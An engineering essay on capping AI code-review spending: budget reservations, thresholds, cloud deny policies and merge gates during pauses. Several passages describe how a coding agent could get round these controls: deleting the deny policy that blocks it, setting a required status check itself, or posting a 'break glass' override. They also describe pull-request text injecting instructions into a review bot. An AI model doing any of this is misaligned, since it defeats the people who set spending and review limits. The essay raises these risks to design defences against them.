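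A real reservation sets money aside before the work starts:

1. The breaker estimates the most that the next call could cost.
2. It adds this to the money already spent and the money it is holding for calls in progress. If the sum exceeds the threshold, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it records the reservation and lets the call start.
4. When the call ends, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

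If no call costs more than its reservation, spending can't pass the threshold. The delay and running-work terms drop out of the formula because the breaker counts the money before the bot spends it.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents under resource limits that uses both reservations and a preflight check. The preflight check refuses a call that doesn't fit the budget, but unlike a reservation, it holds no money for a call that does fit, so another call can use the same room in the budget. If a call definitely never started, the system returns its reservation to the budget. If the call may have run and no better measurement exists, the system charges the maximum.

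Khan gave an agent stuck in a retry loop a budget of two cents and compared five existing controls with a library that reserves money. All five controls went over budget in 30 of 30 runs, and the library never did. Two of the five, a callback inside the agent's program and a gateway called LiteLLM, counted dollars after each call. The other three limited steps or turns and didn't count money. In a separate test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under the step and turn limits reached up to 1,395% of the budget. These budgets are so small that a single call makes a large difference. With a $200 threshold, a gateway that counts after each call would overshoot by a tiny fraction, unless a great many calls were running at once.

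The drawback of reserving is that the breaker refuses work the budget could have covered. Khan's default estimates reserved 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An estimator that adapts to past calls lowered the median to 2.11 times. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

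These ratios are for single model calls, but applying them to whole reviews gives a sense of the effect. The table assumes a $200 threshold and an actual cost of $25.81 per review.

| Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Held per review | Reviews that can start together | Reviews completed one at a time before a refusal | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $129 | 1 | 3 | $77 |
| 2.11 | $54 | 3 | 6 | $155 |
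| 1.1 | $28 | 7 | 7 | $181 |

With the loosest estimate, the breaker pauses reviews at $77 of actual spending, although the team set the limit at $200. Some teams would respond by raising the limit, which would remove much of the protection they wanted from it.

Better forecasts would allow smaller reservations. Bai and colleagues asked coding agents to predict their own token use before starting, but the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. They suggest using such predictions for early budget alerts. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast while the agent works. A forecast can still be too low, and a reservation based on it then doesn't protect the threshold. For a whole review, it is safer to set a hard spending limit and reserve that amount.

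### Two agents and one counter

A counter that works for one agent can fail when two share it. Suppose the threshold is $100, the team has spent $80, and two agents are each about to start a $15 review.

1. Agent A reads the total, $80. Another $15 makes $95, so A may start.
2. Before A's cost reaches the counter, agent B reads the total. It is still $80, so B may start too.
3. Both reviews run, and the team has spent $110.

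Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order of the steps. It can also corrupt the counter. If each agent adds $15 to the $80 it read and writes back the result, the counter ends at $95 and omits the cost of one review.

The solution is to make the check and the reservation a single step that no other agent can interrupt, usually with a lock. A then reserves $15 and raises the total to $95 before B can read it. B's review would bring the total to $110, so the breaker blocks it.

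Khan tested this with three agents making calls in parallel, using budgets measured in thousandths of a cent. The estimate for each call was 31 units, and in most versions the actual cost was 23.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
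| Shared Rust counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget divided among the agents in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| The same divided budget, made larger | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The three disciplined designs never exceeded the budget, but when it was 60 units they also did less work. Two calls actually cost 46 units in total, which would have fit, but reserving units for both required 62. Dividing the budget gave each agent 20 units, too little to start a call.

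Khan had set the model to give the same answer each time, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show that the race happens under these conditions, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. With the unlocked counter, spending exceeded the budget only when three calls cost more than the budget, and it stayed within budgets of 69 units or more. A team that tests its breaker with a generous budget could easily miss the fault.

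Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, offers more protection than a lock. It lets a program hand over a budget but not copy it, so code that shares a budget unsafely won't compile. That helps when several programmers work on the same system and one might forget the lock. It made no difference with a single agent, where a four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

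Review jobs often run on separate machines, so a lock in one program's memory doesn't affect the others. The jobs need a shared database or service that checks the total and records the reservation in one operation. Khan's library doesn't provide this.

### Tracing a charge to its cause

Even an accurate spending total doesn't show which work to stop. Google Cloud applies each cap to one service in one project and, when spending reaches the cap, pauses all new use of that service there. If a review bot and a customer chatbot use the same service in the same project, a review loop can take the chatbot offline.

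To stop only the loop, the breaker needs to connect each charge to four things:

- the pull request and its repository
- the bot that ran the review
- the push that triggered it
- the coding agent, and the particular session, that made the push

Providers' reports cover only part of this. Anthropic can group usage by workspace and by API key, the credential a program uses to make calls, so giving each bot and repository a separate key is an easy way to separate their costs. Another Anthropic report gives each person's estimated Claude Code costs and number of pull requests, but only as daily totals, so someone who opens two pull requests in a day has one combined cost figure. Companies that buy Anthropic's Claude Platform through AWS get a single line for it on the AWS bill, according to Anthropic, and have to look in Anthropic's console for the details. To link costs to a particular pull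 request and push, a team generally needs its own log, which the review job can write when it starts.

Cost per pull request can understate what a fix costs in a stack. If a fix to the first of eight stacked pull requests triggers a review of each, the fix costs about $206, but every pull request shows only $25.81. A breaker that checks each pull request separately could miss the combined spending for several rounds. Grouping the charges by the original fix shows the total immediately, as long as the automatic pushes that follow carry the same identifier.

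The account name on a push may not show which agent made it. With Claude Code, a person's own commits and those of several agent sessions can appear under one name. If each agent included a session identifier in its commit messages, it would be possible to tell them apart.

Spending is hardest to attribute when the agent and the reviews are billed differently. At aisaac, the coding agents ran on a flat subscription, so only the reviews added to the bill. VirtualAgentics' price table has the same gap, listing coding agents on a subscription at $0.00 per comment. The guide also recommends a budget of $2 per pull request in automated pipelines, which covers the tool's own model calls but not the reviews its fixes trigger. At aisaac's prices, a single review would cost almost 13 times that budget.

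A budget on the agent would never trip in this situation, because the agent's recorded spending stays at zero. A breaker has to measure spending on the review account and trace each charge to the agent whose push triggered the review. If it can't identify the agent, it can stop the charges only by turning off reviews for everyone in the repository, and the agent can keep pushing.

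## Choosing the thresholds

aisaac's spending limit of $10,000 was too high to stop its loop in time. A better threshold is a little above the most that legitimate work costs, so the team first has to measure that cost.

### Measuring normal costs

Cloudflare ran 131,246 AI code reviews on 48,095 merge requests between March 10 and April 9, 2026, for a total of about $156,000. The average cost was $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per merge request. The median review cost $0.98, and 99% of reviews cost $4.45 or less.

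These figures combine the bot's three levels of review, which Cloudflare calls risk tiers:

| Tier | Reviews | Average cost | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 | $0.17 | $0.74 |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 | $0.61 | $1.95 |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 | $1.47 | $5.05 |

A $2 review is ordinary in the full tier, but in the trivial tier it is a sign that something went wrong.

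Percentiles make better starting points than averages, because a few extreme cases can distort an average. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which a single pull request accounted for about 45% of the average token total in its group. The cost of one run is hard to predict, but *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that the distribution of costs for a coding task takes little effort to predict. Last month's percentiles are therefore a reasonable guide until something changes.

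The right percentile depends on how many pull requests the team handles:

false trips per month = pull requests per month × share of legitimate ones above the limit

If 1% of legitimate merge requests went over the limit, Cloudflare would have about 481 reviews paused unnecessarily each month, or 16 a day. A team with 400 pull requests a month would have four. A large organisation therefore needs to set its limit at a higher percentile, or people will have to resume too many reviews.

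Cloudflare gives percentiles only for single reviews, so a team needs data from its own log to set a limit per pull request. Multiplying $4.45 by the average of 2.7 reviews doesn't give the 99th percentile for a pull request, because the number of reviews varies and a large change tends to be expensive every time the bot reviews it.

### Limits per review, pull request, day and month

AWS recommends separate limits for each cycle of an agent's work, each task and each day. The same idea works for reviews. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests each working day and has Cloudflare's average costs. It spends $65 on a normal day and about $1,400 in a normal month. It might set these limits:

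| Limit | Amount | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per review | $10 | One review that uses far too many tokens | A loop of normal reviews |
| Per pull request | $25 | A loop on one pull request | Spending spread across a stack |
| Per day | $200 | A stack of loops, or several loops at once | A steady rise |
| Per month | $2,500 | Growth in normal spending | Anything fast, until most of the money is gone |

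The limit per review is meant to catch rare accidents. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, one reviewing agent used 1.8 million input tokens, 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount for a similar change, because its tools didn't limit how many characters they returned. The session finished normally, and nothing else in its record looked wrong.

With a limit of $25 per pull request, the bot can run about 15 average full-tier reviews on one pull request before it pauses. Reviewing a stack of eight pull requests could still cost almost $200 without any of them reaching that limit. On a normal day, the $200 daily limit would pause the bot after it spent $135 on the stack, because the team would already have spent $65.

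The monthly limit is for growth that stays under the daily limit. *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia) reports that Cloudflare's four-week average rose from about 5,600 merge requests a week to more than 8,700, a 55% increase with no loop involved. If its volume doubled, the example team would spend $130 a day, well under the daily limit, but about $2,800 a month.

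A daily limit for a whole organisation can miss a bot stuck in a loop. Cloudflare's reviews cost about $5,200 a day, so a loop that spent $200 would add only 4%, less than the normal variation between days. The same loop would be obvious in the average repository, which spent about $30 in the whole month. Busy repositories spend far more than the average, so each repository needs a limit based on its own history.

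Large changes need higher limits per pull request, though not in proportion to their size. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran the same review-and-fix process on 465 pull requests with three models. Size was the strongest predictor of token use, but a pull request with ten times as many changed lines used about two to four times as many tokens. A team could therefore raise the $25 limit to between $50 and $100 for a change ten times the usual size.

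Token use also depends on the condition of the code. For pull requests of the same size, the study's models used an estimated 28% to 54% more tokens on typical unhealthy code than on typical healthy code, with health measured by a commercial quality score. File length explained most of the difference, because the agents have to read through the files. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. A single limit for every repository would therefore trip more often on old code with long files.

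In *SPOQ*, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) describe a system for coordinating coding agents and recommend a budget of 50,000 input and 10,000 output tokens for a standard task, twice what they give as typical. They also say complex tasks can use three to five times the baseline, so the standard budget would stop most of them. A team that sets limits as multiples of its normal spending should check them against its most expensive legitimate work.

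### FivexL's percentages of a monthly limit

A team can also derive daily and weekly limits from the amount it is willing to spend in a month. The cloud consultancy FivexL describes doing this for its own review bot in *Scaling AI Code Review Without Scaling Your AWS Bill* (2026). FivexL sends a warning when estimated spending reaches 3% of the monthly limit in one day or 15% in seven days. At 9% in one day or 45% in seven days, it blocks the bot until a person removes the block.

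A team that spends its whole limit evenly over a 30-day month spends 3.3% of it a day and 23.3% a week. Both figures are above the warning levels, so the team would get warnings constantly. A team avoids the weekly warning, set at 15%, only if its normal monthly spending is below about 64% of the limit (15 ÷ 23.3).

The daily warning has the same cutoff for a team that works five days a week. Using the whole limit on working days alone means spending 4.7% of it a day, and 3 ÷ 4.7 is also about 64%. The weekly alarms matter more when spending continues through the weekend. For example, if a team spends 2.5% a day for seven days, no single day triggers a warning, but the week's total of 17.5% does.

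The table shows how much room the daily alarms leave for a team with an even five-day week.

| Normal monthly spending, as a share of the limit | Normal working day | Warning at | Block at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.2% | Every normal day | 2.1 times normal |
| 64% | 3.0% | About normal | 3.0 times normal |
| 40% | 1.9% | 1.6 times normal | 4.8 times normal |
| 20% | 0.9% | 3.2 times normal | 9.6 times normal |

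These percentages suit the example team quite well. Its normal spending of $1,400 is 56% of its $2,500 limit, so an ordinary week causes no warnings. The block would come at $225 in a day, close to the $200 in the earlier table.

FivexL's alarms, which it calls "spike detectors", don't enforce the monthly limit. A team that spent 44% of the limit every week would get daily warnings but never trigger a block, and it would finish the month at about 190% of the limit. Adding a block at 100% of the monthly limit would prevent this. FivexL also advises leaving a buffer below the real budget because the alarms use estimated costs. The article doesn't include the company's normal spending, so it is unclear how often its own alarms go off.

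### False trips and late trips

A low threshold stops legitimate work, and a high one lets a bot stuck in a loop spend more before the limit pauses it. The example team can weigh these two risks by looking at what the bot spends on its busiest legitimate days.

Suppose the team has a release week once a month, when the number of pull requests doubles and reviews cost $130 a day. This surge is realistic, since Thakur and colleagues report that Cloudflare's busiest week was nearly double its earlier baseline. On one of those days, someone also pushes a large refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) that goes through 12 reviews at $5.05 each. The refactor adds $61, which brings the day's total to $191. The team would need to raise its $25 limit for that pull request beforehand.

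Suppose a loop starts at 6 p.m. on a normal day, when the team has already spent $65. Each round takes ten minutes, and each review costs $1.68, the full-tier average. A loop on one pull request costs about $10 an hour, and a loop that reviews a stack of eight pull requests every round costs about $81. The table applies a rolling 24-hour limit and ignores overshoot. It leaves out the limit per pull request to show the effect of the daily limit alone.

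| Daily limit | False trips in the release week | Time to stop the single loop | Time to stop the stack | Spent by either loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 3.5 hours | 26 minutes | $35 |
| $150 | 1 | 8.4 hours | 1 hour | $85 |
| $200 | 0 | 13.4 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | $135 |

With the $25 limit per pull request, the single loop would stop after two and a half hours under any of these daily limits.

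To choose between the rows, the team has to estimate what a false trip costs. Suppose it costs $100, roughly an hour of an engineer's time, that one resume is enough for the rest of the day, and that a loop happens every two months. The next table gives the combined monthly cost of false trips and loops. The last column repeats the calculation at aisaac's average of $25.81 per review, with the limits and the team's normal spending scaled up to match.

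| Daily limit | Monthly cost at $1.19 per review | Monthly cost at $25.81 per review |
|---|---|---|
| $100, or $2,169 at the higher price | $518 | $880 |
| $150, or $3,253 | $143 | $1,022 |
| $200, or $4,338 | $68 | $1,464 |

When reviews are cheap, the team should set the limit just above its busiest legitimate day and accept that a loop will cost slightly more before the bot pauses. At aisaac's prices, however, five false trips a month cost less than letting a loop run longer.

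These results depend heavily on how often loops happen. If the team had one loop a year, the highest limit would be cheapest at both prices, though only by about $10 a month at the higher price. Nobody has a good estimate of how often loops happen, and Khan declines to give one. The table also leaves out the harder-to-price risk that people who resume a bot after five false trips in a row will resume it after the sixth without checking.

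An intermediate step can reduce false trips. AWS recommends throttling (slowing the work) for high traffic and a full stop for runaway sessions. Carbowitz and Kumar suggest warning at 80% of the budget, throttling at 90% and halting at 100%. With a $200 limit, the bot would slow down near the end of the busy $191 release day but wouldn't need a person to resume it. Without throttling, the stack loop would go from the $160 warning to the stop in about half an hour. That may be enough time during the day, but it won't help much at night.

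### Rounds, pushes, findings and human activity

A bot stuck in a cheap loop can run for hours before it has spent enough to reach its limit. A breaker can also pause the bot when there are signs that the work has stopped making progress or that nobody is following it.

The simplest threshold is the number of review rounds. Cloudflare's merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports an average of 1.76 rounds of exchange when people reviewed human-written code, and 11.8% more in conversations about AI-generated code. A round of conversation isn't the same as a full review, but both figures suggest that most exchanges end quickly. A limit of ten reviews would leave plenty of room for a typical merge request. The commercial bot CodeRabbit is stricter and pauses after five reviewed commits.

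A round limit can still stop useful work. Someone who pushes every small edit separately could use up ten reviews in an afternoon. In the Milhouse loop, later rounds were still finding real bugs.

Pushes per hour are harder to interpret. With Anthropic's bot, a loop on one pull request makes at most about three pushes an hour, which is a normal pace for a person. Cloudflare's median review takes under four minutes, so a loop there could push much faster. Stacked pull requests can make normal work look like a loop, because one ordinary rebase can update eight of them within a minute. Push rates are therefore more useful for comparing a repository with its own history, for example to notice a busy night in one that is usually quiet.

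Repeated findings are better evidence that a loop is stuck. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 pull requests written by agents and found that repeated revision led to a merge only when the changes converged on what the reviewers wanted. When an agent repeats the same command five times, Carbowitz and Kumar's system stops it and asks a person for help. They added retry limits after one agent tried to install the same package more than 100 times.

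Identical commands are easy to count, but a review bot may describe the same problem differently each time. Cloudflare's bot keeps a list of its earlier findings and marks the ones that developers have fixed, which makes repeats easier to identify. It also has instructions to repeat every unfixed finding, so a repeat may only mean that nobody has worked on it yet. The breaker should count a finding as repeated only if a push tried to fix it. Even then, it will miss loops like Milhouse's, where each review finds a new bug.

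The breaker can also count the reviews since a person last commented, approved or pushed code. This count comes closest to measuring unattended spending. But *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) points out that having AI on both sides of a pull request doesn't mean humans were absent. A developer may be following the agent in a terminal without posting anything. The count can also miss a loop if the agent posts under its user's name, so a team that uses this signal needs its agents to label their commits and comments.

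High spending is weak evidence that an agent is stuck. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises research in which failed attempts at coding tasks cost more than successful ones, and accuracy was highest at intermediate cost. Bai and colleagues also found that an agent's more expensive attempts at the same problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. These results concern coding agents, so they apply more directly to the agent making the fixes than to the review bot.

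### When prices and models change

The number of reviews a dollar limit allows depends on the cost of each review. The table shows this for the $25 limit per pull request and compares it with a limit of ten reviews.

| Change | Cost per review | Full reviews within $25 | Cost of ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cloudflare's average) | $1.19 | 21 | $12 |
| Prices fall by 20% | $0.95 | 26 | $10 |
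| The default model costs twice as much | $2.38 | 10 | $24 |
| The team chooses a model that costs a fifteenth as much | $0.08 | 315 | $0.79 |
| The team switches to a bot with aisaac's average cost | $25.81 | 0 | $258 |

These changes are realistic. The latest version of Claude Fable costs 20% less per token than the previous one and twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models for code review, the most expensive of which cost 15 times as much as the cheapest.

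With the cheapest model, the $25 limit would do little to control a loop. At six reviews an hour, a loop would take more than two days to reach the limit, and the coding agent would keep changing the code throughout. The most expensive bot would reach the limit during its first review. The round limit always stops a loop at ten reviews, but those reviews could cost anywhere from $0.79 to $258. A team should use both limits and stop at whichever comes first.

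Costs can change even when prices don't. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, the software that runs the model as an agent, even though the feature, review requirements and model were the same. Vendors also change what their commands do. Before July 2026, typing "@claude review" on a pull request started a review and turned on reviews for every later push. According to Anthropic's documentation, it now starts only one review.

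A limit that the team tested on one model may also trip much more or much less often on the next. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues used the same safeguards against runaway sessions with all three of their models. With one model, the safeguards stopped at least one reviewing agent on 103 of the 461 pull requests it completed, almost always because the agent was stuck in a loop. The safeguards stopped no agents with the other two models.

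The team should recalculate its limits after any change of price, model or trigger mode, and otherwise about once a month, but it shouldn't automate this for every limit. If the monthly limit is always twice last month's spending, for example, spending can grow by 50% every month without ever reaching it. A person should set the monthly limit as a budget and decide when to raise it.

### Lowering normal spending first

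If normal spending is high and irregular, the limits have to be high too. If the team reduces that spending first, it can set lower limits, and a pause is more likely to indicate a real problem.

The trigger mode has the largest effect on cost. If Cloudflare reviewed each merge request only once, its average cost per merge request would fall 63%, from $3.25 to $1.19, but the bot wouldn't check fixes. Charlie Labs' *Cost controls*, the documentation for a review bot called Charlie, describes a middle option of reviewing the first version and then only substantial updates. It advises defining "substantial" by concrete criteria, such as the size of the change or whether it affects high-risk files.

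Cloudflare's risk tiers cut its review bill by at most 29%. Trivial and lite reviews make up 40% of its reviews but only 15% of the spending. If every review had cost as much as an average full one, the bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $156,000. The real saving is probably smaller, because small changes would be cheaper to review even with every agent running.

Cloudflare appears to base the review tier on the size of the whole merge request, so a one-line fix to a large change gets another full review. A team could instead base the tier on the size of the fix. If every repeat review then qualified for the lite tier, a large merge request would cost about $2.82 instead of $4.54 at Cloudflare's prices. A small fix can break code elsewhere, so fixes to sensitive files should still get the full review.

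Suppressing minor findings can also help, but only if it prevents further reviews. Charlie Labs warns against capping findings as a first cost control because the bot does the work before it decides what to post. A cap of five minor comments also wouldn't stop a loop, since one comment can cause another push. Anthropic's suggestion to post only important findings after the first review is more useful. A coding agent then has no style comments to answer, so the loop is more likely to end.

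This could remove a large share of the comments. In Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer, 55% of the findings were suggestions, the lowest of its three grades. Cloudflare doesn't say how many came from repeat reviews or led to another push, so the effect on the bill is uncertain.

The example team could go further and switch to one review per pull request. Its normal day would cost $24, and its busiest release day, including one review of the refactor, would cost about $53. It could then reduce the daily limit from $200 to $60. If somebody later turned on reviews for every push and a loop began, the loop would spend about $36 before the breaker tripped, compared with $135 under the old limit.

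## Stopping the reviews and the work around them

A spending threshold saves money only if something blocks further model calls once spending passes it. FivexL blocks them by removing the review bot's permission to call models.

### FivexL's deny policy

FivexL had run its bot in one repository and wanted to extend it to the whole organisation, but worried that a misconfiguration or a busy day could produce a large bill. The bot runs in the company's CI system (continuous integration, the automated jobs that build and test each change). It gets its models from Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The control has five steps:

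1. The review jobs run under their own cloud role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. This role can call models only through an "application inference profile", which lets AWS count the bot's use separately.
2. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, records the input and output tokens for that profile. Other model use in the account stays out of the total.
3. A formula multiplies the tokens by AWS's list prices to estimate the spending.
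4. Alarms compare the estimate with the thresholds. A warning alarm posts to Slack, and a blocking alarm also runs a small function.
5. The function attaches a policy to the role that denies model calls. Every later call fails until someone investigates and removes the policy by hand.

The formula in step 3 is easy to get wrong because AWS lists Bedrock's text prices per thousand tokens, while the metric counts single tokens. If the team forgets to divide by 1,000, the estimate is a thousand times too high and a $200 threshold trips after 20 cents of real spending, which somebody will notice on the first day. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the team divides by a million, which is the right divisor for Anthropic's own price list, the estimate is a thousand times too low and the breaker doesn't trip until real spending reaches $200,000.

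The formula also uses only the input and output token counts, so a team whose bot caches its prompts should check that the estimate includes the cached tokens.

FivexL describes the control as "a fast brake, not a ceiling". The training company KodeKloud says this kind of alarm reacts in a minute or two, and AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says a policy change may take a few minutes to work. If the two delays total six minutes, a loop like aisaac's spends another $42.

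AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes the same kind of deny policy, triggered by AWS Budgets. Budgets runs hours behind, so the same loop could spend thousands of dollars before the policy takes effect. Once in effect, the policy is equally strong in both designs, and almost all of the difference comes from how quickly each design measures spending.

FivexL's policy denies the ordinary ways to call a model, but it leaves out the action that creates batch jobs, which AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* also denies. This matters only if the role could otherwise start batch jobs, and a review bot doesn't need to.

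### Where to enforce the stop

Cloud permissions are one of six places where a team could put the stop. They differ mainly in what can get around them.

| Place | How it stops a review | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's prompt | The model has instructions to stay within a budget | A model that misjudges its spending, or text in the pull request that overrides the instructions |
| The bot's code | The program checks the total before each call | A bug, or another script that requests reviews |
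| The CI workflow | A job checks the total before the review starts | An edit to the workflow file, or a review that starts some other way |
| A gateway | The gateway refuses the call | A key that works directly with the provider |
| Cloud permissions | The cloud platform refuses calls from the bot's role | Another role or provider, or anyone who can edit the role's policies |
| The provider's account | The provider refuses further use | A second account, or an administrator who raises the cap |

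A budget written in the prompt is a very weak control because the model has no access to the bill and its input may include text written by strangers. Cloudflare strips certain tags from merge request descriptions because an author could use them to insert instructions into the coordinator's prompt.

The bot's code and a gateway can both check total spending before a call goes out. An answer on AWS re:Post argues that only such a check can stop a request before it costs money, since a system that reads logs detects each call only afterwards. Cloud permissions can refuse a call immediately, but KodeKloud points out that they can't track spending. FivexL's function connects them to a spending meter, which can't block calls itself.

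For a team that runs its own bot, the strongest arrangement is probably a gateway plus cloud permissions. The gateway checks each call, and the permissions let only the gateway's role call the models, so the bot can't bypass it. The gateway still has to be set up to block calls. In AWS re:Post's *Real-Time Spend Governance for Amazon Bedrock with an Autonomous Spend Agent*, an AI agent monitors spending behind a gateway and proposes a stop, which takes effect only if the team has opted in to hard enforcement.

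A spending limit on the provider's account is a good but blunt backstop. Google Cloud reports that many companies had built their own spending stops from destructive measures such as detaching the payment method. Newer caps are gentler but still affect much more than a review bot. When a project reaches its spend limit, AWS pauses the entire project, including any breaker function that runs there, and permanently deletes its data if nobody acts within 90 days. One of AWS's optional early controls deletes reserved model capacity, along with the weights of any custom model that uses it. A team that relies on such a limit should give the bot its own project.

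An account cap can also end unexpectedly. If someone moves a capped project to a different billing account, Google Cloud lifts the cap automatically and charges can start again.

Customers of a hosted bot have fewer choices. aisaac could have lowered the account limit, changed the trigger mode, or stopped its own coding agents.

### Who can change the limit

None of this helps if the program spending the money can also lift the block. Many coding agents have instructions to clear obstacles, as Osmani's /ship does with failed checks. An agent with such instructions and enough cloud permissions could trace a failed review to the deny policy and delete the policy, while still following its instructions. Giving the review bot those permissions is also risky, because a pull request could contain text that directs the model to use them.

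The AWS re:Post design gives the power to a separate function, whose role can only edit the policies of one named role and write logs. That function also needs protection, because permission to write a denial also allows writing a new permission. An agent that can change the function's code can therefore give the review role any permission. Both cloud companies separate these powers in their own products. Google Cloud has a specific permission for changing a spend cap, and AWS lets only a project's owners manage its spend limit.

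The weak point is often a developer's own computer. aisaac's agents ran on the team's machines, where an agent can often use any login the owner has left open. If the owner administers the cloud account, the agent in effect does too. Anyone who can lift the block should do it from an account that no agent uses.

### New reviews, queued reviews and the coding agent

Denying model calls stops new reviews from spending money, but it doesn't stop everything around them.

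Under FivexL's design, each push during a pause still starts a CI job, which fails at its first model call. A coding agent that repairs failed checks may then change the code and push again, starting another job that fails. These jobs add nothing to the review bill, but the agent can use tokens and build time all night on a problem that isn't in the code. It is better for the job to check for a pause first and, if there is one, report that reviews are paused.

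Reviews queued during a pause can become expensive when someone resumes the bot. If eight stacked pull requests each receive five pushes during the pause and the system saves every trigger, it will then release 40 reviews, which would cost about $1,032 at aisaac's average price. Keeping only the newest push for each pull request cuts that to eight reviews and about $206. The team loses very little because, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check has to pass on the latest commit, and results from earlier commits don't count.

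The breaker also needs to stop the coding agent, which may still be working through old comments or merge conflicts and pushing unreviewed code. If the breaker can reach the agent's machine, it can end the agent's session. It can also revoke the agent's push access from anywhere, which leaves the unfinished work intact on the agent's disk. The agent needs its own account for this, because otherwise the developer would lose push access too.

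If the breaker announces the pause in a comment on the pull request, an agent watching for feedback may try to answer it. The breaker should stop the agent before commenting, or send the notice to Slack instead.

### Cutting reviews off or letting them finish

A review that stops at 80% of aisaac's average cost has used about $21 and posted nothing. Finishing it would cost another $5. So it usually makes sense to let ordinary reviews finish once they are running, and to refuse new ones.

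Under FivexL's policy, a running review fails at its next model call, because AWS checks permissions at every request, even for credentials that it issued before the policy changed. Google Cloud's cap lets requests in progress finish, but each request is a single model call, so a review that needs 20 calls still couldn't make its remaining calls.

To let whole reviews finish, the breaker has to act on reviews instead of calls. It can use two thresholds. At the first, say $200, the CI job starts no new reviews but lets the running ones finish. At the second, the deny policy blocks all calls. In the earlier example with eight reviews running and a five-minute delay, spending reached at most $441, so a second threshold of $450 would trip only if something unusual happened, such as one review using far more tokens than the others.

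Speed matters more for the hard stop. Cloudflare's review jobs fetch their model settings from a central service, and when an engineer disables a provider there, every running job switches away from it within five seconds. Cloudflare built this for outages, but a pause setting there could take effect in running reviews sooner than a permissions change.

A review that stops early may still have findings worth posting. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers return their findings in a structured format, so ordinary code could publish the completed parts without paying for another model call. The comment has to list the reviewers that didn't finish. Otherwise a developer may see two minor findings and assume that the security reviewer found nothing, when it never ran.

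A third possibility is to continue with a cheaper model. *Tokenomics at scale* (Chandapillai, Persson, Mettu and colleagues) describes a system at Jamf, a company that makes software for managing Apple devices. The system denies an engineer access to Claude Opus at 80% of a daily budget and to Claude Sonnet at 100%, but never blocks the cheaper Claude Haiku. This lets a person keep working, but it is less suitable for a review-fix loop, because the cheaper model still posts review comments and the agent still answers them.

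### The merge gate during a pause

Many teams make the review a merge gate, so a pull request can't be merged until the bot approves it. When the spending limit pauses the bot, the simplest options are to block all merges or allow them all. Blocking them can hold up an urgent security fix over a weekend, and allowing them lets in unreviewed code.

On GitHub, which of these happens can depend on a detail of the workflow file that nobody chose with a pause in mind. GitHub's *Status checks* and its troubleshooting guide give these rules for a required check:

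| What happened to the review | Result on GitHub | Can the pull request merge? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or commit message skipped the whole workflow | Pending | No |
| A condition skipped the review job | Success | Yes |
| The review job depended on a job that failed | Skipped | Often yes |
| The job reported "neutral" | Neutral | Yes |
| The job failed, timed out or asked for someone to act | Failure, timed out or action required | No |

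The cases in the second and third rows are easy mistakes to make when building a breaker. An obvious design has one job that checks the budget and a second that runs the review if the first passes. When the money runs out, the first job fails and GitHub skips the second. If only the second is a required check, the pull request can then merge without a review. GitHub's remedy is an "always" condition, which makes the second job run regardless so that it can report the pause itself. "Action required" is the most accurate result for it to report.

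CircleCI, another company that runs CI jobs, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. CircleCI explains in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it decided not to report them at all, partly because reporting them as successes could let people bypass required checks. A skipped required job would therefore block merges for a team using CircleCI, while GitHub's own system might allow them.

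A coding agent may also be able to pass the gate itself, because GitHub lets anyone with write access to a repository set the result of any status check. An agent that pushes code there has write access. To prevent this, the team can configure GitHub to accept the result only from one particular GitHub app.

### Different rules for different changes

The team can decide in advance what each kind of change needs during a pause, so it doesn't have to choose between blocking all changes and passing them all.

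| Change | What it needs during a pause |
|---|---|
| Documentation, or a few lines of low-risk code | A quick look from a colleague, and a bot review later |
| An ordinary feature or fix | A full review by a colleague |
| Login, encryption, payments, or the CI workflow itself | A review by a specialist, or a wait until the bot resumes |
| An urgent fix | An override by a named person, with a record and a review afterwards |
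| Any change with a serious finding still open | A person has to resolve the finding first |

Cloudflare's bot sorts changes into risk tiers with ordinary code rather than a model, so the sorting could continue after the budget runs out. About 19% of its reviews were in the trivial tier.

For urgent fixes, Cloudflare lets a human reviewer comment "break glass", which forces an approval regardless of what the bot found. The system checks for this comment before the review starts, so it works even when the AI provider is down and should also work during a spending pause. Engineers used it 288 times in a month, on 0.6% of merge requests, which is few enough for someone to check each case afterwards. But an agent that posts under its user's name could also write the comment, so the override should require approval from an account that agents can't use.

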